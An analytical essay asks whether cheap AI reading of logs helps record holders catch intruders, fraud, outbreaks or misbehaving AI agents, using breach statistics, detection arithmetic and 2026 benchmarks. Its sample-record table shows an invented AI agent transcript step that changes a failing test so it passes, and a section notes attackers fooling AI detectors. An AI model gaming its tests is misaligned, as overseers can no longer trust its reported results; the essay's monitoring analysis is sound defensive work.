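# Does cheap AI analysis favor whoever already holds the logs?

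## The argument and its five premises

Organizations that run computer networks, payment systems, laboratories or AI models keep logs, which are time-stamped records of events such as a login, a payment, a lab result or an action by a piece of software. They keep far more logs than their staff could read. Investigators of a break-in often find that the victim already had the evidence in its own files. Verizon, an American telecommunications company whose forensic team investigates break-ins for paying clients, reported in a study with the US Secret Service that 87 percent of victims had evidence of the breach in their log files and missed it (Verizon, 2010).

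That finding suggests an argument about artificial intelligence. If the evidence was there and people lacked the time to read it, then software that can read it cheaply should help whoever holds the logs more than it helps the people they are trying to catch. The same reasoning applies to banks looking for fraud, health agencies looking for outbreaks, and AI developers looking for misbehavior in their own systems. But the argument rests on several separate claims, and the break-in figures support only some of them.

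### Evidence that nobody had read

Verizon had found much the same thing two years earlier in its *2008 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2008), which covers more than 500 investigations from 2004 to 2007. In 70 percent of cases, a third party told the victim about the breach, often after tracing fraudulent use of the stolen data back to the victim. Employees who noticed something odd in their daily work discovered 12 percent of the breaches. Event monitoring and log analysis, which are meant to detect breaches, led to the discovery of 4 percent. Yet the investigators judged that in 82 percent of cases the victim could have discovered the breach by paying closer attention to information it already had. In nearly two-thirds of cases, months or years passed before the victim knew.

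The gap remained in Verizon's *2012 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which draws on 855 incidents. Log review uncovered about 1 percent of the breaches, and 8 percent of those at larger organizations. Yet log evidence was available in 84 percent of the cases that Verizon itself investigated, and its investigators found the breach by reading the logs. They sometimes used crude methods, such as plotting the size of a log file by day or counting remote logins by month, and looked for outliers. According to Verizon, a few commands on an ordinary Linux or Windows machine are enough for this.

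More recent figures come from Unit 42, the incident response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Its *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025), based mainly on more than 500 cases between October 2023 and December 2024, found critical evidence of the initial intrusion in the logs in 75 percent of incidents. In one ransomware case, the software watching individual computers recorded the intruder moving from machine to machine, but the traces of the original break-in were in network logs that nobody monitored. The *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which covers more than 750 later cases, gives no updated percentage but describes the same problem. Critical data often existed but was stuck in separate systems, and in 87 percent of incidents the investigators had to consult two or more sources to work out what had happened. The company's blog post announcing the report,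 *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), says that "when we look back forensically, the evidence is in the logs." Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in this diagnosis, because it sells detection products and its reports recommend pooling security data and applying AI to it.

These percentages have other limitations. They all come from organizations that needed outside investigators. A company that read its logs and removed the intruder on the first day would rarely be included, so the figures probably overstate how often logs go unread. Break-ins that left no trace and were never discovered are also missing, which makes the estimate of how often evidence exists too high. Investigators also start out knowing that a break-in took place and roughly when. Verizon concedes that its examples look obvious only with "glorious 20/20 hindsight." The 87 percent is therefore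 the share of known victims whose logs held something that an informed searcher could find. Someone searching the same logs without that knowledge would presumably find less.

### What a log is and who holds it

A record is a single entry in a log, and the record holder is the organization that collects, keeps and can search the records. The attacker is whoever the record holder is trying to catch, such as an intruder or a fraudster. The term is "pathogen" for disease and "agent" for an AI system that carries out tasks by operating other software. The table gives an invented sample record for each of the four settings.

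| Setting | Record holder | What the holder is looking for | Sample record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | The organization that runs the network, sometimes with a cloud provider or security contractor | An intruder, or an employee abusing access | 02:17:09, account jortiz, remote login accepted, address 203.0.113.40 |
| Payment fraud | The bank that issued the card, and the card network | Someone using a stolen card or account | 14:03:22, card ending 4821, $312.50, electronics store, number typed by hand, approved |
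| Disease surveillance | The laboratory, and the health agency it reports to | A pathogen spreading between people | Specimen 7718, collected March 3, patient aged 34, *Salmonella* detected |
| Monitoring of AI agents | The developer that runs the agent | An agent acting against its instructions | Step 41, reasoning: "the test still fails, so I will change the test"; action: overwrite test file; result: success |

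The last of these comes from a transcript, the stored text of an agent's run. A transcript includes the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the software tools it called and what they returned. A developer may have a monitor, a model or program that reads transcripts and flags suspected misbehavior.

Few of these records are conclusive on their own. The login at 02:17 might be an intruder with a stolen password or Ms. Ortiz on the night shift. Unit 42 describes intruders who work almost entirely through the network's own legitimate tools, a practice known as "living off the land," so their commands, logins and configuration changes look like an administrator's. Interpreting such a record usually requires other records, such as where Ms. Ortiz logged in from last month and what the account did at 02:18. Reading logs therefore takes much more work than scanning a list, and the amount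 of work is important to the argument.

### The five premises

The claim that cheap AI analysis favors the record holder follows only if all of these hold:

1. Harmful acts leave records with the holder.
2. The cost of reading is what left those records unread.
3. AI reads the records well enough.
4. The other side gains less from the same cheap analysis.
5. The holder is willing and able to act in time.

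Whether harmful acts leave records depends on coverage, the share of harmful events that leave any record with the holder, and retention, how long the holder keeps that record. The Verizon and Unit 42 figures are the most direct evidence on this, but they exclude undetected break-ins.

The reports are much less clear about why the records went unread. Verizon blamed a lack of staff, tools or processes, and cheap AI analysis would most plainly relieve the shortage of staff. But the 2008 report says that most victims already had the technology, people and know-how but seldom used them, and that the breakdown was in the process. If a few commands would have exposed some of these intrusions in 2012, the effort of reading the logs cannot be the whole explanation, because those cases required very little. Unit 42 blames disconnected systems, some of which resulted from buying 50 or more separate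 security tools. An AI might well connect sources that a tired analyst would not, but somebody still has to give it access to them.

Reading "well enough" involves two rates. The hit rate is the share of recorded harmful events that the analysis flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless records that it flags. An unread record of a harmful event counts as a miss, so organizations that hardly looked at their logs had hit rates near zero whatever the logs contained. False alarms take up the holder's time even when the reading is free.

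Cheap analysis gives one side an advantage only if it helps that side more than the other. It could help every bank and still leave banks worse off if fraudsters gained more from it.

There may be little time to act. In the fastest quarter of the intrusions in Unit 42's 2026 data, stolen data left the network within 72 minutes of the initial compromise, down from 285 minutes a year before, although the median across all cases was two days. Someone who reads the log the next morning can learn how a 72-minute theft happened but can't stop it. Willingness to act is a separate matter. Verizon's investigators commonly learned in interviews that an employee had noticed strange activity but said nothing, because the employee either didn't know what to do or thought it was unimportant.

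An invented example shows how the premises combine. Suppose that 80 percent of harmful events leave a record, that the analysis flags half of those, and that the holder acts in time on half of the flagged events. The holder then stops 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20 percent, of the harmful events. Analysis that flagged every recorded event would raise this only to 40 percent, because some events would still leave no record and some responses would still come too late. Now suppose that attackers also use AI and double their attempts from 100 to 200. Even with perfect flagging, the number of successful attempts rises from 80 to 120, although the holder now stops 80 instead of 20.

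### Lohn on observing networks

The fullest published form of the argument concerns computer networks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do, and asked how advances in AI might strengthen or weaken each. One argument for the defenders' advantage is that they can observe their own networks.

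Lohn argues that a defender can install logging and scanning wherever it likes, and so can watch the traffic entering the network, the programs running on each machine and the behavior of each user. It cannot watch everything, but it can choose to watch almost any part. It can also monitor openly, as long as this does not slow the network too much, whereas an intruder who looks around risks discovery. But defenders often lack the skill to interpret the results. Small organizations cannot employ security staff around the clock as large ones do, so AI that could investigate alerts reliably and on its own would be "a substantial boon for defense," Lohn writes.

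He adds that defenders typically truncate their data, discarding potentially useful material, so as not to overwhelm the people who have to read it. The Verizon figures do not show this. If he is right, the effort of reading records affects which ones exist as well as which ones get read. A holder with AI to read the logs would have less reason to discard them, so cheaper analysis could raise coverage as well as the hit rate. Storage still costs money, however, and data that a holder has already discarded cannot be recovered.

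The right to inspect everything on a network also helps an organization little if it doesn't use it. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who led offensive hacking at the US National Security Agency, as saying that his team put in the time to know a target network better than the people who designed and secured it. In Joyce's account, his team knew which technologies were actually running, not just which ones the defenders had meant to use.

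Lohn gives two limits on what AI can add. One is mathematical. Signal detection theory, the study of how well an observer can tell a signal from background noise, sets bounds on what any defender can detect and on how aggressive an attacker can be while staying hidden. A standard result of this kind is simple to write down. Let p(x) be the probability that a harmful event produces the record x, and q(x) the probability that a harmless event does. Then for any method of flagging records one at a time,

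hit rate − false alarm rate ≤ ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible records. Suppose a log shows only whether each login came by day or by night, and that 10 percent of honest logins come at night against 30 percent of an intruder's. Flagging every night login gives a hit rate of 30 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent, a gap of 20 points, and no rule can do better than 20. If the intruder keeps the same hours as the staff, the gap is zero. A more intelligent reader is no help at that point. Richer records might be, since an intruder who matches the staff's hours may not match their locations or their typing.

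The other limit is that attackers can deceive AI models. Someone who knows how a model responds to patterns can make it detect things that are not there or miss things that are, and Lohn notes that this holds for every category of AI, including the kinds used in security. Intruders are well placed to try it because they choose some of what goes into the log, such as file names and the timing of commands. Lohn does not assume that the problem will shrink as models become more capable. Progress may make them harder to fool, but historically, models that took in more complex inputs and made more complex decisions could be deceived in more ways.

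Lohn reaches no single verdict on whether AI will favor offense or defense in cyber conflict, because he considers the domain too varied for one. He calls his assessments of the individual arguments preliminary and uncertain. He also allows for the outcome in the invented example above, where AI speeds up defense more than attack in each encounter, but more attacks still succeed because there are so many of them. According to the summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research center where Lohn works, defenders could gain more than attackers, but AI would have to reliably do the work that now overwhelms them, and they would have to keep up with the faster discovery of new weaknesses and tactics. The summary describes that advantage as "far from guaranteed."

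## What a record holder gains when reading gets cheaper

When an important input becomes cheap, economists expect people to use more of it. They also expect its complements, the things people use with it, to become more valuable and its substitutes to lose value. In photography, for example, cheap computer arithmetic raised the value of digital camera parts and lowered that of film chemicals. *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (Gans, Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2016) applies this reasoning to AI, which it treats as a fall in the cost of prediction. Prediction here means producing new information from known information, so it includes deciding whether a login belongs to an intruder.

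The economists divide any activity into data, prediction, judgment, action and outcome. When a patient comes in with pain, the X-ray is data, the diagnosis is prediction, weighing the treatments is judgment, and giving one of them is action. For a network owner, the logs are the data and flagging a record is the prediction. Bylin's (2022) summary of the economists' later book, *Prediction Machines*, lists data, judgment and action as the complements of prediction. Cheap AI should therefore make logs more valuable, which the argument for the record holder depends on. But it should also make people more valuable if they can decide how much an alarm matters and act on it. An organization with years of unread logs and a small security team is short of people, so it may gain little from more logs.

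*Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) turned the idea into a formal model. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action, which has the same payoff in every state of the world, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the state. Prediction gives information about the state. Judgment is the work of finding out the risky action's payoff in each state. In the basic model, someone who has not done that work takes the safe action whatever the prediction, so prediction alone has no value to them. The paper shows that prediction and judgment are complements as long as judgment is not too difficult.

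One of their examples is a bank that cannot be sure whether a card payment is fraudulent. It needs to know what it loses by approving a fraud and by refusing an honest customer. Suppose the bank would lose the full amount if the $312.50 payment in the table of sample records were fraudulent and it approved it. If refusing an honest customer costs $5, the bank should refuse the payment whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 5/(5 + 312.50), or 1.6 percent. If it costs $50, because offended customers move to another bank, the threshold is 13.8 percent. The bank cannot learn which of these costs is right from better predictions of fraud.

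A reader of the 2016 post objected in a comment that a model that predicts what a person would do replaces that person's judgment and makes it less valuable. The economists' own example is a self-driving car that learns to predict what a human driver would do. A model that learns from analysts' past verdicts could replace their judgment in the same way. The 2018 paper partly accommodates this objection, since it holds that the effect of better prediction on judgment in complex environments depends a great deal on whether better prediction allows automated decisions.

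### A model of the gain

A simple invented model shows how much the complements matter. Suppose that a record holder reads all its records and follows up every alarm, and that each harmful event leaves either one record or none. The holder's net gain, compared with reading nothing, is

MchsL − Nk − [Mch + (N − Mc)a]F.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of records | 1,000,000 |
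| M | Number of harmful events | 20 |
| c | Coverage: share of harmful events that leave a record | 50% |
| h | Hit rate: share of recorded harmful events that the reader flags | 90% |
| a | False alarm rate: share of harmless records that the reader flags | 0.1% |
| s | Share of catches that the holder acts on in time | 50% |
| L | Loss averted by acting in time on one event | $20,000 |
| k | Cost of reading one record | $1 for a person, near zero for a machine |
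| F | Cost of following up one alarm | $100 |

Of the 20 harmful events, 10 leave a record and the reader flags 9. The holder acts in time on half of those, which averts $90,000 of losses (MchsL). Reading the records at $1 each costs $1 million (Nk), so nobody would pay people to do it.

If k falls to zero, the $1 million bill disappears, but the holder still loses money. The expression in square brackets is the number of alarms, made up of 9 true ones and about 1,000 false ones, because the reader flags 0.1 percent of the 999,990 harmless records. Following them all up costs about $100,900, or $10,900 more than the holder saves.

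With free reading, the net gain can be rewritten as

number of alarms × (precision × s × L − F),

where precision is the share of flagged records that are in fact harmful. Following up the alarms pays only if precision exceeds F/(sL), which is 1 percent here. The actual precision is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9 percent.

Near-zero reading costs are realistic for simple detectors. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a large technology company's systems and estimated that detection cost under $0.0003 in computing per million events. The limit was how many alerts analysts could read in a day. The invented model is more generous because it lets the holder buy any amount of follow-up at $100 an alarm.

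### Rare events and false alarms

The reader in the example is right about 99.9 percent of harmless records, yet more than 99 percent of its alarms are false. The cause is the base rate, the share of all records that come from harmful events, which is only 1 in 100,000. If b is the base rate, Bayes' theorem gives

precision = bh / [bh + (1 − b)a].

When b is tiny, false alarms outnumber true ones unless a is about equally tiny.

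In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) worked this out for a hypothetical small computer network with a couple of dozen users, a million records a day, and two intrusions a day that affect ten records each. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 only 66 percent of its alarms are real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent are. The hit rate matters much less. Lowering it from 100 to 70 percent, with false alarms at 1 in 100,000, reduces the share of real alarms only from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor for a detector is its ability to suppress false alarms. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high.

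He expected faster computers to make matters worse, because they would produce more records without a matching rise in intrusions. He also believed that staff would lose faith in a system if half its alarms were false. Nobody had run experiments on this for intrusion detection, so he relied on studies of industrial settings such as power stations and paper mills. That part of his argument may not apply when software follows up the alarms, because it depends on how people react to false ones.

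The arithmetic also depends on whether the detector judges single records or whole accounts. Axelsson left open how much data a detector should examine before it decides. Suppose that his million records belong to 24 accounts and that intruders have taken over two of those accounts. The base rate per account is then 1 in 12, which is far more manageable, but only if the detector weighs each account's records together. Each account produces about 42,000 records a day, so a detector that judged them one by one, with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, would still raise a false alarm on about a third of the honest accounts. A language model can weigh records together, unlike a rule that matches single lines.

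A record holder who makes detection rules stricter to reduce false alarms may miss more attacks. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules matching a general characteristic create significantly more work for analysts, though security teams believe these rules catch more attacks.

The much-cited figure that 99 percent of security alerts are false positives was one lead analyst's remark, though *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) cites it as an empirical rate. The remark appears in *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), which surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's systems for attacks. Another practitioner, responding to the survey, reported that 50 of every 200 alerts were legitimate. The study also found that most of the supposed false positives were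 "benign triggers," where the rule matched correctly but the activity had an innocent explanation. For example, one company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and every sale set off an alarm for a database attack that uses those words.

*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines 14.4 million network alerts recorded between December 2020 and July 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, an American research facility with a nine-person security team. Only 1,114 alerts, or about 0.01 percent, came from successful attacks. There were three such attacks, and one produced 1,101 of the alerts. At least 27 percent of all alerts came from failed attempts and 49 percent were benign triggers. The researchers could not determine the cause of the rest. Automatic blocking handled 45 percent of all alerts, which left nearly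 14,000 a day, or about 1,500 for each member of the team. The facility's network is unusually open to outside researchers, so a company with a closed network might see a different mix.

### A second reader

A holder can raise precision by having another reader check the alarms. Suppose a second, independent reader examines the 1,009 alarms in the invented example and keeps 95 percent of the true ones and 1 percent of the false ones. On average, 8.55 true alarms and 10 false ones remain, so precision rises from about 0.9 percent to about 46 percent. Follow-up now costs about $1,900, and the net loss of $10,900 becomes a net gain of about $83,600.

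The second reader can use more text and time per record, because it reads only what the first one flagged. Wei and colleagues split the work among several AI agents, which used 5.7 times as much text as a single agent and took 3.4 times as long. That is easy to do for 1,009 records, though it might be impractical for a million.

The 1 percent is harder to achieve than it looks. It has to hold for the harmless records that already fooled the first reader, and these are likely to be the strange ones. If Ms. Ortiz's 2 a.m. login looks suspicious to one reader because it cannot see the staff schedule, it will look suspicious to any other reader without the schedule. Suppose that the second reader repeats the first one's mistake on a share q of the false alarms and passes only 1 percent of the others. The number that survive is then

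1,000 × [q + (1 − q) × 0.01].

If q is 5 percent, about 60 false alarms remain and precision is 13 percent. If q is 20 percent, 208 remain and precision is 4 percent. Shared misses cause a similar problem when a holder uses two readers to catch more attacks. Two readers that each miss 10 percent of attacks will together miss 1 percent if their misses are independent, but 10 percent if they miss the same records.

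In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found that separate review worked much better than self-review for AI agents doing alert triage, the task of deciding whether to close an alert or pass it to an investigator. When an agent reviewed its own decision with its earlier reasoning still in view, it corrected 16 wrong decisions and reversed 79 right ones. When the agent wrote and answered checking questions, it corrected 25 and reversed 132. In the researchers' design, a separate judge weighed each proposed decision against a challenge from another agent and could ask for more evidence. This corrected 31 wrong decisions and reversed no right ones. All three methods used the same underlying model, so separating the reviewer may help even without a different model, although the chance to gather more evidence probably helped too.

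Typical second readers do much worse than the invented one in the example. According to *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for security investigations, experienced analysts recognize about 85 to 90 percent of true alarms and reject 70 to 80 percent of false ones. Those rates would raise precision in the example to only 2.5 to 4 percent. A language model in Canale's simulation removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw but also dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. At those rates, precision would be 5 or 6 percent.

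Results can be better when the readers draw on different evidence. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) combined many weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees and detected all 592 attacks with only two false positives. But such a test can count only the attacks that somebody has identified. *ADR* (2026) reports figures from the daily use of a system that monitors AI agents inside a company. Analysts judged 34 percent of the sessions that the system's automated tiers sent them to be true positives, 17 percent to be correct but not malicious, and 49 percent to be false. The largest group of true positives involved exposed passwords and other credentials, which are relatively common, so this precision may not hold for rarer attacks.

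Once precision is high, better reading adds little. In the invented example, a perfect reader would raise the net gain from $83,600 to $99,000. If instead every harmful event left a record, or the holder acted in time on every catch, the gain would roughly double, to just under $170,000. As the economists' argument predicts, cheap and accurate reading has made coverage and speed worth paying for instead.

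### Returns to more data

Sheer volume may improve the accuracy of a large record holder's AI only slowly, because the error in a statistical estimate typically shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) found that longer sales histories improved forecasts of product sales, but adding more products made essentially no difference. If logs are similar, a bank learns more from a longer history of each customer than from a larger number of customers. The comparison is loose because shoppers, unlike some bank customers, do not try to defeat the analysis.

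For rare events, the total number of records can be especially misleading. Testing a reader on a million harmless records measures a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent very precisely. But if the holder knows of only ten recorded intrusions and the reader flags nine, the standard error of the 90 percent hit rate is √(0.9 × 0.1/10), or about 9.5 percentage points. Another billion records of ordinary traffic would not reduce that error. The holder lacks labels (confirmed verdicts on past records), particularly confirmed cases of harm.

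More records also mean more false alarms, because the term (N − Mc)a grows with N. When Canale made the simulated fleet of machines ten times larger, the share of attacks found within a limit of ten false alarms a day fell by half. A large holder therefore needs either more people to investigate alarms or a lower false alarm rate to do as well as a small one.

### When attack and defense both scale up

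So far only the record holder has had better tools. Scholars of conflict call the relative advantage of attackers and defenders the "offense-defense balance", although Lohn notes that the term can refer to different outcomes, such as the incentive to attack, the extent of the damage or the difficulty of each side's task. In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe asked how this balance changes when both sides invest more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts their finding that, in cybersecurity, more investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

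When an attacker and a defender both get better at finding weaknesses, the number the attacker can exploit can rise and then fall. In an invented example, a program has 100 weaknesses, and the two sides search for them independently and equally well. The attacker can exploit any weakness that it finds and the defender misses. If each finds 10 percent of them, the attacker can exploit 100 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9. If each finds half, the number rises to 25. If each finds 90 percent, it falls back to 9, and at 99 percent it is about 1.

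Not every technology follows this pattern. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found wide variation across military settings, with missiles likely to favor the attacker. It adds that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a weaker one. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cautions that the result helps defenders only if they invest.

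In the example with 100 weaknesses, the defender eventually wins because it can find nearly all of them. A log holder may be unable to stop nearly all harmful events by reading, because M(1 − cs) of them succeed even if the reader is perfect. In the model that is 15 of 20, and the number doubles if attackers double their attempts. To benefit from growth on both sides, the holder would have to record more of the harmful events or act on them faster.

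## How well AI reads intrusion logs

How well AI reads intrusion logs depends mostly on how much of the work someone has already done for it. In one test from 2026, the best model earned 93.9 percent of the points on set questions about a known break-in. In another, the best model searched raw logs for attacks without any clues and flagged 3.8 percent of the malicious events. Most security work falls between these two tasks.

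### From event to response

Detection software checks a network's records as they arrive and raises an alert when one matches a rule's pattern, such as a remote login outside office hours. Suppose Ms. Ortiz's login at 02:17 triggers an alert. In triage, an analyst checks her shifts and the addresses she usually connects from, then closes the alert or escalates it to an investigator. The investigator works out what the account did next, which machines it reached and whether any data left the network. In the response, the team disables the account, disconnects the affected machines and resets passwords.

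Threat hunting has no alert to start from. A hunter searches the raw logs for an intrusion that the rules have missed.

Language models now do parts of most of these steps, including writing the rules. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that reads published reports on attacks, including their images, and drafts detection rules for cloud services with 92 percent precision and 98 percent recall. Most of the drafts compile into working queries. The precision and recall figures measure the drafts, and a well-drafted rule can still raise many false alarms on a busy network. The main tests of 2026 cover triage, investigation and hunting, but none let a model carry out the response.

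### Questions about a known break-in

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested models on a public training exercise from Splunk, a company that sells log-search software. The logs record two attacks on a fictional company, a website defacement and a ransomware attack. The models had to answer 31 questions worth a total of 10,300 points. They could search the logs and make a few outside lookups, such as who had registered a web address. After a wrong answer, they received a hint and could try again for fewer points. For 23 of the questions, they also received context from earlier parts of the exercise.

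Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9 percent of the points, GPT-5.6 Terra 92.1 percent and Claude Fable 5 88.4 percent. The whole Opus run cost less than $29 in model and lookup fees, not counting the log system or any human review.

Splunk published the exercise in 2017, so the models may have seen the answers in training and earned some of these points from memory. When the researchers asked the questions without providing logs or tools, Opus 4.8 still scored 50.0 percent and the older GPT-5.5 scored 54.9 percent. GPT-5.6 Terra scored only 18.4 percent and Fable 5 only 14.6 percent, so these two probably found most of their answers in the logs. Their scores with the logs are better evidence than the winner's that current models can do this kind of investigation.

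The questions also give the model clues. Asking which address attacked the website reveals that someone attacked it and roughly which records to search.

Other kinds of guidance also help. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) tested models on 30 tasks and found that they did better when they followed a fixed sequence of steps than when they reasoned freely. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four small models an alert that read only "Suspicious behaviour", along with a statistical overview of the surrounding half hour. Without further evidence, no model called the attack malicious in any of its 100 runs. When the models could choose from a list of prewritten searches, they called it malicious in 81 to 100 percent of runs.

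This was a single, simple attack, with 286 failed logins on one account. GPT-5-mini, the model that scored 100 percent, labeled all its harmless runs "uncertain," so an analyst would still have had to check every false alarm.

### What extra spending buys

Kassianik and colleagues also compared how models perform on investigations and on attacks. The attacks were 39 challenges from hacking competitions, in which a model has to recover a hidden string of text, often by breaking into a practice system. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an inexpensive Chinese model, solved 76.1 percent of these with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86.4 percent with a limit of $2.10. On the investigations, it scored 73.0 percent with a limit of $2.10 and only 73.9 percent with a limit of $4.20, although it made nearly 500 more tool calls at the higher limit.

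Those two comparisons cover different price ranges. The researchers also replayed completed runs to see how each model would have scored if it had stopped at $0.80 per attempt, which allows a comparison at the same spending limit.

| Model | Attack challenges solved, $0.80 limit → full budget | Investigation points earned, $0.80 limit → full budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% → 74.4% | 91.3% → 93.9% |
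| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% → 86.4% | 73.0% → 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% → 94.0% | 74.1% → 81.0% |

With extra spending, Opus 4.8 gained far more on attacks than on investigations, but its investigation score was already above 91 percent and had little room to rise. GPT-5.5 gained more on investigations, but its attack score was already near the ceiling. Only DeepSeek v4 Flash had plenty of room to improve and did not. The evidence that extra spending helps attackers more than investigators therefore comes largely from one model.

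Attackers may be able to turn cheap computing into results by trial and error more easily than record holders can. Kassianik and colleagues suggest that extra money spent on an attack buys more chances to recover from false starts, whereas in an investigation it often buys more searches after the model has overlooked the important field. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* adds that attackers get feedback when an exploit works, while defenders have no clear sign that they have found everything.

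Safeguards complicate the comparison. Fable 5 refused all 117 of its attack attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, and DeepSeek v4 Flash refused nothing. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol's success rate on attacks rose from 9.4 to 87.2 percent, while its investigation score fell from 91.4 to 78.8 percent. The researchers do not attribute either change to the verification alone, since the runs also differed in date and possibly in OpenAI's systems.

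### Hunting without an alert

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) removed the questions and hints. The researchers hid recordings of real attack techniques in databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records, after shifting the times and disguising the names. A model had to query the database and flag the exact time of each malicious event.

Claude Opus 4.6 found 3.8 percent of the malicious events on average, the most of the five models, and no run by any model found them all. To pass, a model had to find at least half of the events in every category of attacker behavior, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Opus 4.6 reached that level in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models did not reach it in any.

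Kumar is the chief executive of Simbian, which sells an automated security platform. Simbian later extended the test to 11 models. Kumar argues in Williams (2026), *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, that models need a "sophisticated harness" of surrounding software, and says that Simbian has reached 95 percent accuracy at customers' sites with some of these techniques. The poor scores of unaided models therefore suit the company's business. Models did much better in an earlier Simbian test that started from alerts, completing 61 to 67 percent of the investigation tasks, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Simbian launches new security benchmark with AI SOC LLM Leaderboard*.

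The 3.8 percent figure may also understate how well the models work in practice. It is the share of events found, but a record holder may need to recognize only one or two events to learn that it has an intruder. Williams reports that Opus 4.6 found an average of 46 percent of the attack evidence per category. Both figures can be right if some categories contain far more events than others. For example, a model that found 9 of 10 events in one category and 9 of 990 in another would average 45 percent per category but find only 1.8 percent of all events.

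Another limitation is that Chona and colleagues derived the answer key from detection rules in Sigma, a common format for sharing them. A team running those rules in conventional software would presumably have had alerts for the same events. The results therefore show little about how well AI finds intrusions that no rule describes, which are the main reason to hunt for threats.

The better models also cost more to run. In Black Hat MEA's extended test, Opus 4.6 found 4.49 percent of the events at $17.98 per run, GPT-5 found 2.24 percent at $1.07, and Gemini 3 Flash found 1.44 percent at $0.19. If cost scaled with log size, Opus 4.6 would cost roughly $130 to $240 per million records. That is far less than it would cost to pay people to read them. But a company that records a billion events a day would pay well over $100,000 a day to have the model read them all, so the cost of reading logs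 this way is not yet near zero.

These scores describe models from early 2026. MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?* lists Opus 4.7 among the 11 models tested, but Opus 4.6 came first. The test predates GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, which did well on guided questions in July and may also hunt better.

### Real alerts that agents close

In triage, the alert points to a record, but the agent has to decide what else to look up. Tsegai and colleagues tested this on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded network activity. Attacks had caused 225 of the alerts. All the main results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. One of the researchers works at Google, which sells security software.

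The researchers compared five common agent designs. The simplest made up to three searches and decided in one pass. Of the other four, one searched step by step, one took a majority vote of three investigations, one reviewed its own decision, and one wrote questions to check itself. The designs missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts. The simplest missed the fewest and processed the least text.

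Many of the misses followed searches that returned nothing. The step-by-step agent dismissed 98.6 percent of the attack alerts when none of its searches found a record, and 30.3 percent when at least one did. The agents often treated an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, though it may mean only that they searched for the wrong name or hour. Across the five designs, 211 of the 602 wrong dismissals came from investigations that found no records. These figures show only a correlation, and attacks that leave few related records may be harder to recognize anyway. But 199 of the 225 attacks were caught by at least one of the five designs, against 134 for the best single design, so the same model with the same tools could usually find the evidence.

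The habit is easy to overlook because it usually gives the right answer. Investigations that found no records also led to 937 correct dismissals of harmless alerts.

In the researchers' own design, a challenger and a judge review the investigating agent's decision. This design missed 3.1 percent of the attack alerts and escalated 18.4 percent of all alerts. It records a search that finds nothing as an unresolved gap in the evidence. The judge allows an alert to be closed only if there is positive evidence that the activity was harmless or the investigation was sufficiently complete.

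The independent challenge and the judge reduced false alarms, but they do not explain the low miss rate. All 31 of the judge's corrections in the main test changed wrong escalations to dismissals, so none recovered a missed attack. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigating agent working alone caught 92.6 percent of the attacks, the same as the full design, and processed less than a fifth as much text. Adding the challenge and the judge raised precision from 91 to 98 percent, although the overall improvement on this small subset was not statistically significant.

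The investigator's search method must therefore account for most of the fall in misses. The investigator got an empty result in only 10 of the 225 attack investigations, compared with 97 to 208 for the other designs. The researchers had adjusted the agents' instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may explain part of its lead.

The attacks in this test were also so uniform that a simple filter would have beaten the multi-agent design. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed 2.2 percent of the attacks and raised no false alarms, though it would fail on a network where broken links set off the same rules. The multi-agent design missed all three alerts from one rarer type of scan and one of the two alerts in which an intruder gained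 higher privileges. On a second recording, with more varied attacks, it caught 19 of 20 and raised 2 false alarms.

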